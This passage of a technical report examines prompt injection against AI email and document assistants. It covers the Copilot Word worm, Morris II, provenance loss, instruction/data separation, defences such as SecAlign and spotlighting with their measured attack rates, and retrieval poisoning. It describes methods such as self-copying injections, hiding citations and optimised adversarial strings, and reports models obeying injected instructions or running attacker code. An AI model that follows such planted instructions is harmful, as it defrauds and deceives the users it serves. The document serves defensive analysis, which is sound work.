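The rule could make some answers worse. Suppose Anna has forwarded the attacker's email and Maria asks which account to pay for invoice 1042. The rule excludes the supplier's original invoice but admits the forward, so the assistant has only the attacker's account number. Without the rule, it would have had two conflicting numbers and might have warned Maria.

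The company could reduce the loss by applying the rule only to some employees. Office 365 IT Pros suggest covering likely targets such as executives, using administrative units, which are a way of grouping accounts. According to Microsoft's documentation, this type of policy doesn't support administrative units, but Asböck writes that an administrator can define which users it covers. The company could then exempt Maria, but fraudsters often target people in her job.

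An allowlist, which names the outside senders whose mail the assistant may read, is more flexible, but it leaves out new suppliers and customers until someone adds them. Each entry also adds a company whose mailboxes an attacker could break into, so a long allowlist offers much less protection than a short one. Suppose, for illustration, that Maria's list had 200 suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a break-in during a year. The chance of at least one break-in that year would be about 87%.

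An internal-only rule doesn't help an assistant for a private mailbox, because all customers of a large webmail company share a domain. An allowlist of individual contacts would work better, but the assistant would have to rely on the webmail company to stop one customer from posing as another.

Reddy and Gujral propose a compromise in which the assistant searches internal sources by default, includes external ones only when the user explicitly asks, and never mixes the two in one answer without authorisation. If Maria asked about an internal project, a stranger's email could not enter the context and steer the answer. They argue that EchoLeak would have failed for this reason, though they base this on the design and ran no experiments. The proposal would help less with Maria's invoice question, which can only be answered from external mail. Once she asks the assistant to look there, it may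 retrieve both the supplier's message and the attacker's.

All these rules determine which messages the assistant may read. An administrator who adds supplier.example to an allowlist probably wants Maria to get answers about invoices, and does not intend to let the supplier direct her assistant. Unless the developer enforces that distinction elsewhere, the supplier's text enters the context like any other text and can influence what the model does.

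### Injections that spread through colleagues

An injection can also include an instruction to copy the injected text into whatever the assistant writes next. If the assistant puts the text in an email or document that a colleague's assistant later reads, the process can repeat. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated such a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, on email assistants they had built for the purpose. They named it Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

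Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed in July 2026 that something similar could happen in Copilot in Word, a widely used commercial product. *Context Collapse, Part 3*, a post on his blog En Klype Salt, describes an employee who downloads a market analysis from a website she trusts, not knowing that an attacker has compromised the site and hidden instructions in the document. She gives it to Copilot as source material for a financial report. Copilot may treat the hidden instructions as part of her request, change figures in the report and copy the instructions into it. She then shares the report with a colleague, who uses it as source material for another one, and the same thing happens again without the original document or the website.

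By the second report, checking the sender does not help, because the employee is a real colleague who sent the file from her own account and believes it is accurate. An internal-only email rule would not have kept the attack out either, because it arrived as a download. It then moves between people whom the company's rules treat as trusted.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on March 6, and Microsoft released a first mitigation on April 3. On April 9 he confirmed that it stopped his original wording, but the same day he got the attack to work again with a different task, manipulating financial figures. The second mitigation, on July 14, upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. A day later he reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6. When he published on July 28, after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft, he knew of no robust fix for this kind of attack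 and withheld the exact text.

His demonstration shows that each step can work, but how far such a worm would spread in a real company depends on how people reuse documents. Suppose colleagues use each infected document as a source for *k* new ones on average, and the instructions copy themselves with probability *p* each time. Each infected document then leads to *kp* more infected documents on average. If *k* is 3 and *p* is 40%, that average is 1.2, and the number of infected documents tends to grow. If a defence reduces *p* to 30%, the average falls to 0.9 and the spread eventually dies out. A partial defence can therefore be very effective against a worm, even though it would leave Maria exposed to an attacker who only needs to succeed once.

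Måløy advises users to treat outside documents as untrusted, review them before giving them to Copilot and check the results carefully before sharing them. Reviewing the source document will not always help, because the instructions may be invisible on the page. Comparing the figures in the finished report with the original data is more likely to expose a change, but it uses up some of the time Copilot saved.

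### How provenance gets lost

To tell Anna's request from a stranger's, an assistant needs each piece of text's provenance, a record of where it came from and who handled it. Mail systems record a sender for each message, but assistants work with pieces smaller than a whole message.

The record of who wrote what can first be lost when the indexing program cuts messages into passages. Anna's forwarded email might be split into one passage with her note and the original sender's name, and another with only the false account number. If the program labels every passage with the sender of the whole message, the account number will appear to come from Anna. The search doesn't correct this. The retrieval systems studied in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) rank texts by their similarity to the user's question, regardless of who wrote them.

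Email programs distinguish quoted text from the sender's own words only by convention, and the conventions vary. One program indents the quoted message, another puts a symbol before each line, and a third adds a line with the original sender's name and the date. A program that converts an email to plain text may drop the indentation. Formatting was also lost in the Word attack. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, reports that Word removed colour and font size before passing the document to the model, so instructions invisible to a reader reached Copilot as ordinary text.

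Summaries lose even more information about where a claim came from. Suppose the assistant reads Anna's forward and writes, "The account for invoice 1042 has changed." Maria pastes this into a note for her team. The note carries her name and no sign that the information came from a stranger, so the next assistant to read it has no basis for treating the claim as untrusted. A developer can prevent this by giving every summary the labels of all its sources, so that a summary with even one external source is labeled external. The labels must also survive copying and pasting between programs. Over time, a large share of the company's documents may be labeled external, which makes the label less informative.

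Citations can help Maria trace an answer to a particular email, but an attacker may try to suppress them. The EchoLeak attacker used the email to ask Copilot not to mention it, and Reddy and Gujral explain that the answer therefore gave the victim no sign that an external email was involved. Constantin reports that the Word attacker instead disguised the instruction to copy the hidden text as a rule for tracking sources.

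A sender's name in the text is no evidence of who wrote it. Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages* describes how Copilot adds emails to the model's input as text, with separators that mark them as emails and not as part of the user's question. The assistant's software can take a sender's name from the mail server's records and write "From: Anna" above a message, but an attacker can type the same words in the body of an email. The model receives the same characters in both cases, and it can't look up a DNS record or check a signature by reading them.

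Reddy and Gujral suggest that the software tag external text and that the system prompt tell the model not to follow commands inside the tags. Such tags are better evidence of origin than a typed name, as long as the software takes the origin from the server's records and removes any imitation tags from the message. But the model still receives the tags as text, next to the attacker's passage, and nothing forces it to follow the system prompt.

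## Why language models do not keep instructions apart from data

A model will often treat retrieved text as untrusted if the system prompt tells it to. But neither that instruction nor a tag around the attacker's email can guarantee this, because the model receives the system prompt and the email as one sequence of tokens.

### One sequence of tokens

Before the model runs, software splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. The system prompt, Maria's question, the supplier's invoice and the attacker's email all become part of one long list. From a list of *n* tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

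*P*(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

Nothing in a language model's calculation records who wrote a token. Developers of chat models insert special tokens to show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and they can put similar marks around retrieved mail. But these marks are also tokens, and they have an effect only because the developer trained the model on many examples in which the right answer followed the instructions after one mark and not those after another. The boundary is therefore a learned tendency, which can be strong or weak. An operating system, by contrast, runs code that checks whether a program has permission to open a file and refuses if it doesn't, regardless of any wording inside the program.

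The developer can't stop Maria's mail from influencing the output, because the assistant needs it to answer her question about invoice 1042 usefully. The mail should affect what the answer says, while Maria alone decides what the task is. But inside the model, both kinds of influence pass through the same calculations. The attention layers compute how much weight to give each earlier token when producing the next one, and a token from the attacker's email can receive as much weight as one from the system prompt.

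### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a problem that looks very similar. Programs send queries to a database in a language called SQL. A careless program looks up an invoice by pasting a website visitor's input directly into a query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of an invoice number, the database may run it.

Parameterised queries fix this. The program first sends the query with a placeholder where the visitor's input will go:

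SELECT account FROM invoices WHERE number = ?

The program sends the visitor's input separately, as a value, and the database only compares it with the stored invoice numbers. If the value consists of SQL commands, the database searches for an invoice with that text as its number and finds none. Rewording the commands doesn't help the attacker, since the database never interprets the value as SQL.

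In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A database handles instructions and data in inherently different ways, so engineers could build a defence on that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, and has no equivalent of the placeholder used in SQL queries. Developers can train a model to give priority to some text, or mark the rest as data, but David C describes such methods as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

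David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges for them. Maria's assistant can read her whole mailbox and the attacker can't, so the attacker tries to get the assistant to read it for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

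This argument shows that the model's design offers no guarantee, but not how often a model will fail. A learned boundary could in principle fail too rarely to matter, and David C says only that a complete fix may never come. An engineer can establish that a parameterised query is safe by examining how the database works. For a language model, the evidence has to come from tests, which cover only the attacks that somebody tried. OpenAI similarly admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

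SQL injection took a long time to fade, even though parameterised queries fix it completely. David C recounts that researchers described it in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. The worry is that companies are now building language models into most of their applications in the same way, with no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt later.

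### Honest email is full of requests

Database engineers also had the advantage of knowing what correct behaviour was. An invoice number, for example, is never supposed to be a command. Correct behaviour is harder to define for email, because people send it largely to ask for things, and Maria wants help with many of those requests.

Suppose a supplier's email contains the sentence "Please send us the signed contract by Friday." How the assistant should handle this sentence depends on what Maria has asked it to do.

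| Maria's request | What the assistant should do with the supplier's sentence |
|---|---|
| "Which account do I pay for invoice 1042?" | Leave it out, because it has nothing to do with the question |
| "What do I have to do this week?" | List it as something the supplier wants |
| "Draft replies to my suppliers." | Write a draft about the contract for Maria to check |
| "Do what this supplier asks." | Find the contract and confirm with Maria before sending it |

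The rule "Ignore instructions in email" gives the right result only in the top row. An assistant that followed it literally would leave the contract off Maria's to-do list, and she might miss the deadline. A better rule is to treat a request in an email as information about what the sender wants, and to act on it only as far as the user has asked. But an attacker can write a message that seems to fall within what Maria asked for. If she has asked for help with suppliers' questions, an email asking for "the latest contract" looks like a supplier's question.

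The sentence alone therefore doesn't determine whether the assistant should act on it. This complicates training a model to separate instructions from data, since the same sentence would need a different label for each of Maria's requests.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not protect the user from lies. If the attacker writes only that the supplier's account for invoice 1042 has changed, the email contains no instruction, and the model can report the new account number as data. False documents planted in the company's files can mislead the model in the same way.

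Parameterised queries have this limit too. If a fraudster gets a false account number into the company's table of suppliers, a query that is safe from injection will still return it. The remedy in both cases is to check the number against a source the fraudster can't write to, such as a record the company has already confirmed by phone.

### Marking the retrieved text

Delimiters, markers placed before and after each email like the tags that Reddy and Gujral suggested, are the simplest attempt to give the model a boundary. The software can choose markers the attacker can't guess, so that a forged one doesn't match.

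Spotlighting, a group of techniques from Microsoft researchers, goes further by changing the retrieved text throughout. In datamarking, the software inserts a special character between the words of the email to mark the origin of every part. In encoding, the software converts the email into a code that the model can read but that doesn't look like ordinary instructions. Encoding requires a fairly capable model, because a weaker one may make mistakes with the encoded text. David C accepts that marking data makes injection harder, and that even simple tags around outside text can help.

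Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much simple marking helps some fairly recent models. Their benchmark, *INFUSE*, has 40 tasks for AI agents that work through a computer's command line, such as fixing software errors and organising files. The researchers planted injections from 56 attack scenarios in material the agents would come across, including file contents, file names and program output. They tested 19 models including, among the newest, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

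Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, over 26,220 runs. Another language model judged whether each attack had affected what the agent did. Automatic checks for concrete traces, such as a stolen file, gave an average of 15.4%. Averages for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The lowest figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short.

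Newer and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as genuine prerequisites of the task and carried them out alongside the user's work. It completed that work in 94.3% of attacked runs, so the user may see nothing wrong. A command-line agent can't ignore every instruction it finds, because real documentation includes instructions it needs to follow, such as which program to install before starting. Maria's assistant likewise can't ignore every request from her suppliers.

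To compare defences, Nguyen and colleagues ran 20 of the attacks on five models, using up to 10 tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. With no defence, the attack success rate was 58.2%.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Paraphrasing the text the agent reads | 41.9% |
| Delimiters naming the type of source | 25.7% |
| Explicit instructions not to follow injected text | 14.3% |

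Delimiters lowered the attack success rate for all five models. Paraphrasing raised it slightly for two of them, and would be a poor choice for invoices, where a single changed digit matters. Warning the model in plain words worked best, though one attack in seven still succeeded. These attacks came from a prepared set, whereas an attacker who knows the warning's wording can write an attack to get past it. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues, described earlier, show how much that can raise the success rate.

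The defences also affected how well the agents did their jobs, sometimes for the better. With the explicit warning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate of completed tasks rose by 42.4 percentage points, perhaps because injections no longer diverted it from its tasks. The rate for Gemma-3-12B, a smaller open model, fell by 16.9 points with the warning and by 18.3 points with delimiters. A developer who adds a warning to an email assistant would therefore have to test whether the assistant still handles legitimate mail properly.

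These percentages don't apply directly to email. When the researchers repeated 456 successful combinations of task and attack with the same model in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again. The software around a model can evidently change the result greatly, and an email assistant differs more from a command-line agent than the two coding tools differ from each other.

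### Training the model to respect the boundary

A warning in the prompt relies on what the model has already learned about following instructions. Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples.

OpenAI's version, called the instruction hierarchy, ranks the sources of text in the context, with the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above retrieved content. Training on examples of conflict between these levels teaches the model to follow the higher one. The model may still follow a lower-level instruction if it is compatible with those above it. This suits email better than a ban on all lower-level instructions, but someone or something still has to decide what is compatible.

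StruQ and SecAlign, two methods from academic researchers, draw a sharper line. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, describe how both work before attacking them. StruQ begins with a base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, and proceeds as follows:

1. The developer reserves special tokens that separate the instruction part of the input from the data part.
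2. The training examples include normal ones, in which the model should follow the instruction, and others with an extra instruction in the data part. For these the correct output ignores the extra instruction.
3. When the finished model is in use, a filter deletes the reserved tokens from all incoming text, so an attacker can't forge a boundary.

The filter is ordinary code and works much like protection against SQL injection. An email can't contain a real boundary token, however the attacker words it. But the filter only guarantees that the boundary is in the right place. The model's training still determines whether it ignores an instruction on the data side.

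SecAlign uses the same kind of separators and filter, but starts from a model that already follows instructions and trains it on pairs of answers. Suppose the instruction is to summarise an email that contains a request for a list of contracts. The preferred answer is a summary and the rejected one is the list. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. This teaches the model to prioritise the instruction part over the data part, but it doesn't cover the case where Maria has asked the assistant to follow the instructions in an email.

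Known handwritten attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time against both StruQ and SecAlign. Researchers then tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack that adds a short string of tokens to the injected instruction and repeatedly swaps tokens in that string to make the attacker's chosen output more likely. GCG succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign.

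Pandya and colleagues wanted to know whether SecAlign had really solved the problem or GCG was just a poor test of it. They write the attacker's goal as

LLM(Combine(*x*_trusted, *x*_adv)) ≈ *y*_target

where *x*_trusted is the user's instruction, *x*_adv is the text the attacker controls and *y*_target is the output the attacker wants. The attacker has to find a suitable *x*_adv. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and 25 positions to fill, there are 100,000²⁵, or 10¹²⁵, possible strings, so the search needs good guidance. GCG takes its guidance from gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the output. Pandya and colleagues found that these made little difference against SecAlign, and that a search without them did about as well. GCG's failure was therefore weak evidence that no successful string existed.

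Their own attack uses the model's attention layers to find tokens that make the model concentrate on the injected instruction and give little weight to the rest of the context. With up to 25 added tokens, it succeeded 57% of the time against a SecAlign version of Llama-3 and 75% against a SecAlign version of Mistral. Success generally rose as the researchers allowed more tokens, reaching as much as 80%. With more tokens, GCG also began to break both defences. An email can be thousands of tokens long, so the length of the string would hardly constrain Maria's attacker.

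The researchers assumed that the attacker had the model's internal weights and knew the whole context, which they admit is often unrealistic. Maria's attacker doesn't know how she will word her question and probably can't get the weights of a commercial model, so the 57% and 75% do not estimate the risk to her mailbox. They do show that the earlier rates near zero depended on the choice of attack. SecAlign also had a 32% attack success rate in the LLMail-Inject contest, which used simulated email. Pandya and colleagues did not test the instruction hierarchy because OpenAI has not released it, but they say it operates on the same principles.

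### What the system cards report

The companies with the most widely used models now test for prompt injection themselves and publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has released the most detail. Several of its figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs injection tests on many companies' models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for that older model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a test of 19 scenarios that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in the spring of 2026.

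| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gray Swan, 19 scenarios | 1 | about 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan, 19 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 5.5% |
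| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate would have reached about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were lower, so everything the testers tried failed against some of the targets.

Rows from different tests are not comparable. Opus 4.6 looks almost four times as vulnerable as the older Opus 4.5 on a single attempt, but a harder set of attacks could explain the whole difference. Newer models did much better than older ones within the same test. Mythos Preview's rate stayed near zero even after 100 attempts, a large improvement on anything available a year earlier. This suggests that training has produced a fairly strong boundary between instructions and data, even though none is built in.

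The Decoder reports that attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 as a browser agent, which operates websites for the user. If the scenarios were independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, which can include safeguards outside the model. These safeguards make a large difference. In an article drawing on the card for Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported a 31% hijacking rate for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged. A company that builds its own email assistant on one of these models gets the model's resistance but not necessarily the other safeguards, so the zero is the wrong figure for it to rely on. It is also unclear whether outside safeguards were running in the Gray Swan tests, which is another reason for caution with the table.

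OpenAI's published percentages are harder to interpret. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these are the shares of attacks that failed, 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 0.01% of direct ones. The tests may have differed in difficulty, but one would expect such a gap if it is easier for a model to learn that a user can't overrule the developer than to learn which sentences in a retrieved document are part of its task. The percentages also leave out the number of attempts, the type of task and any safeguards outside the model, so 97.13% can't be ranked against Anthropic's results.

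When VentureBeat compared AI companies' disclosures in March 2026, it found that Google reported only relative improvements in resistance to injection, which don't show customers how many attacks still succeed. Anthropic had published attack success rates for 1 to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor Google had published success rates by number of attempts or compared results with and without safeguards.

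The figures above describe models that are no longer the newest, because the companies replace their models every few months. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed a new card from Anthropic the same month.

A good benchmark score may also miss what matters most for email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. The card's own tests cover coding, computer use and web browsing but have no separate category for email. In a separate test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. That test did not involve injected emails, but Maria's assistant would face the same kind of claim if a message said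 that her manager had already approved the new account.

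## How retrieval decides which messages reach the model

When Maria asks her assistant about invoice 1042, a search picks the few passages that the model will read. The model can't follow an injected instruction that never enters its context, so its resistance to injection matters only if the search picks the attacker's message.

### Ranking by similarity

Engineers call the vector for each passage an embedding. When Maria asks a question, the same kind of model computes an embedding for the question, and the search compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

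sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *d* is the embedding of a passage. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The assistant keeps the *k* passages with the highest similarity (top-*k* selection). Researchers often set *k* to 5.

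Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a simplified example with three, Maria's question might have the embedding (2, 2, 1) and the supplier's invoice (1, 2, 2). Both vectors have length √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3, so their similarity is (2×1 + 2×2 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.

| Message | Embedding | Similarity to Maria's question |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's email with the false account number | (2, 3, 1) | 0.98 |
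| Anna's reminder that invoice 1042 is due | (1, 1, 0) | 0.94 |
| Supplier's invoice with the real account number | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 |
| Delivery notice for order 88 | (0, 1, 2) | 0.60 |

If the assistant keeps the two highest-scoring passages, on Tuesday it would have retrieved Anna's reminder and the supplier's invoice. On Thursday it retrieves the attacker's email and Anna's reminder, so the only account number in the context is the false one. The attacker's email scores higher than the supplier's invoice because it is entirely about paying this invoice, which itself also covers goods and delivery.

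The formula does not account for who wrote the passage. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) gives the example of a peer-reviewed clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same subject, which can have very similar embeddings. A high score shows only that a passage is relevant to the question, and a good forgery is relevant enough to score high.

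### Retrieval and influence

An attack on a searching assistant has to meet two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out in *PoisonedRAG*, an early demonstration. The search must return the planted text, and the text must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(influences the answer | retrieved)

Zou and colleagues planted five false texts for each of 100 questions in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attacker couldn't see the collection or query the search system or the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the assistant gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, a standard set based on Wikipedia, and to 99% and 91% of the questions from two other sets.

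Attacks rarely worked when the planted text was designed only to be retrieved or only to influence the model. When the text only repeated the question, the search returned it every time, but the attacker's answer appeared just 3% of the time. The search never returned text optimised only to influence the model, and the attacker's answer appeared 2% of the time.

The 97% comes from conditions that suited the attacker, who knew the exact question and planted five texts, the same number the assistant retrieved. As a result, about 96% of the text the model received on Natural Questions was the attacker's. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports a 62% success rate for the same attack with GPT-4o-mini and a different set of questions. PoisonedRAG's planted texts contained false statements but no instructions, so it is better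 evidence about false information than about prompt injection.

### A single planted message

Chang and colleagues complained that most studies of indirect injection skip retrieval, for example by putting the attack in the latest email and having the user ask about that email. They planted one text per question in 11 public collections, using 100 questions from each. A generic injected instruction never reached the top five search results. They then used an automated method to find a short string that made the planted text more similar to the expected question. With ten added tokens, the text reached the top five for 95.6% of questions on average, and for every question in seven of the collections. Larger and newer embedding models were no safer. Finding a string cost about $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's embedding models.

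The failure of the generic instruction offers limited reassurance, because its text was unrelated to the questions. When Chang and colleagues planted a false statement about the right subject, without any added string, the search returned it for 46% to 100% of questions, depending on the collection. Maria's attacker is already writing about invoice 1042, so the attack may need no optimisation.

An attacker who does optimise has to guess both the question and the embedding model. Strings tuned for one model sometimes worked badly on another, and for one pair of models the retrieval rate was only 10%. Chang and colleagues tested only embedding-based search. Copilot's index combines embeddings with keywords, so the 95.6% may not hold there.

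They then tested email assistants, using one employee's mailbox from the public archive of the energy company Enron. They wrote ten questions about common subjects in that mailbox, such as how to handle missing deals, and planted one malicious email for each. The table gives the success rates for the version of the attack with the highest similarity scores.

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
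|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Add a phishing link to an outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the injected text into an outgoing email | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run the attacker's code, one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run the attacker's code, several cooperating agents | 80% | 36% |

The search returned the malicious email in 98% to 100% of trials for every goal, but the attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 98%. Retrieval was necessary, but the outcome also depended on the email's instructions and the assistant's design. GPT-4o almost never ran the code when one agent did all the work, but usually did when several agents shared it, perhaps because the agent that ran the code received the request from another agent and never saw the email.

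The goal closest to Maria's case, making the model give a fixed answer, had low success rates. But that answer was always "Yes", which was implausible for questions that asked for a number or a procedure. A plausible account number might succeed much more often. Both models are also old, and newer ones may follow the injected instructions less often. But upgrading the language model doesn't improve a company's search, so the malicious email could still reach the context just as easily.

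### Whether a large mailbox dilutes an attack

A hostile email can reach the model even if Maria has 50,000 messages, because top-*k* selection depends on rank and irrelevant messages rank too low to displace it. Adding thousands of newsletters to the mailbox in the example would leave the same two passages at the top. Chang and colleagues found no relation between a collection's size and its vulnerability. Their attack reached the top five for every question in a collection of 5.4 million texts and in one of 36,000.

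Competition from relevant texts affected whether the attack succeeded. In the collection of 8.8 million texts, the fifth-best genuine text had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding many more texts containing the correct answers. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with a medium-sized addition and to 3% with a large one. An attack designed to make each text more persuasive remained more successful, falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%. Retrieving more passages from the original collection helped little, because most of the extra passages were irrelevant.

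A large mailbox therefore protects Maria only if it contains many genuine messages that answer the same question. For invoice 1042 there may be just one. The supplier's older invoices would show the same account number, so an assistant that also searched for those would have more evidence against the attacker. But the attacker can claim that the supplier has changed banks, which would be consistent with the old invoices.

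### Requests for the latest messages

When a user asks for the latest mail, the assistant selects messages by date rather than by similarity to the question, so the attacker's message doesn't have to match what the user asked. Tests that guarantee the attacker's message is retrieved, as some levels of the LLMail-Inject contest did, are therefore realistic for this kind of request.

When an assistant retrieves only the most recent messages, an attack depends on when the email arrives. If the assistant summarises the latest 20 messages and Maria receives ten an hour, each message stays within reach for about two hours. An attacker who doesn't know when she will ask may miss that period or have to send repeatedly, which other defences are more likely to detect. A busy mailbox offers some protection because new messages push older ones out. With a topic search, the attacker's email remains available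 for as long as Maria keeps it, but it has to match what she asks. An assistant that handles both kinds of request can be attacked either way.

### Separate indexes and sender-based ranking

A developer can index external mail separately and limit how many of the *k* places it may take. If three of five places are reserved for internal messages, a stranger's email can't take those places, however similar it is to the question. An internal-only rule is the extreme case. But the supplier's invoice is external too, so the attacker's email could still displace it unless known suppliers had their own index. The reserved places would also be wasted on questions that only external mail can answer. Like Reddy and Gujral's proposal to keep internal and external sources apart, this control is based on a design argument, not measurements.

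Sender-based ranking keeps one index but multiplies each similarity by a weight for trust in the source:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(source of *d*)

If known senders had a weight of 0.9 and strangers 0.5, Anna's reminder would score 0.85, the supplier's invoice 0.80 and the attacker's email 0.49, which would put the invoice back in the top two. But if the attacker wrote from the supplier's compromised mailbox, the false email would score 0.88 and rank first again.

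Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested this formula with ten questions on 120 health documents, ten of which were written to mislead. The share of misleading documents in the top five results fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14, and for two questions it rose. The attacker in this test did not try to disguise the source, and documents falsely labeled as trusted were harder to suppress. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. In email, the formula would put new suppliers and customers at a disadvantage, as an allowlist does.

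The test is too small to establish how well source weights work, but it shows that a stranger's message can still reach the top five when few trusted senders have written about a subject. This happens because a weight only changes the order of the candidates.

### Combining answers from several passages

RobustRAG has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage, then combines the answers. A malicious passage can directly affect only the answer generated from it, and the combined answer favours claims that several passages support.

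In tests by Zhang and colleagues, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of a prompt injection attack from 94% to 28%, and that of the PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 31%. However, *RADAR* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, reports that with ten passages and no attack, RobustRAG was less accurate than ordinary RAG, at 60.4% compared with 77.2%. With an injection in the first passage, RobustRAG's accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 24.8% for ordinary RAG.

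Aggregation works badly when the attacker supplies most of the passages. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted five false texts per question, written to rank highly. RobustRAG only reduced the attack's success rate from 72.2% to 69.2%, and the time to answer 100 questions rose from about 3 minutes to 25. Maria's attacker could send several emails with the same false account number, while the real one appears in a single invoice. The software would have to count independent senders instead of messages, and even then it might find only one sender for each number, the supplier and the attacker.

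TrustRAG looks for suspicious groups of similar passages and removes them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PoisonedRAG and similar attacks succeeded against it 3% to 6% of the time. Attacks using Yang and colleagues' texts succeeded 48% of the time.

The way researchers write the planted texts can also make a defence look more effective than it is. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations and confirmed that at least eight used texts containing the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's did. A defence can catch such texts by detecting the repetition. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the repeated question, the search still returned 93% of the texts, but the share missed by their version of RAGuard, a filter for retrieved passages, rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations also gave no false positive rate for the setting in use,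 so readers can't tell how many legitimate documents the defence would have removed.

### Reranking by relevance

Many assistants already have a second ranking step. The search collects perhaps 100 candidates, and a slower model called a reranker reads each one together with the question and keeps the best few. Yang and colleagues found that a reranker trained only on harmless documents removed most existing prompt injections, because an instruction with the question attached doesn't resemble a good answer.

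MINE, a method from Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), makes the selection more finely. It cuts the retrieved text into spans of a sentence or so and looks for the set *S* with the highest value of

−½ log(1 − sim(*q*, *S*)²) − α Var(*S*)

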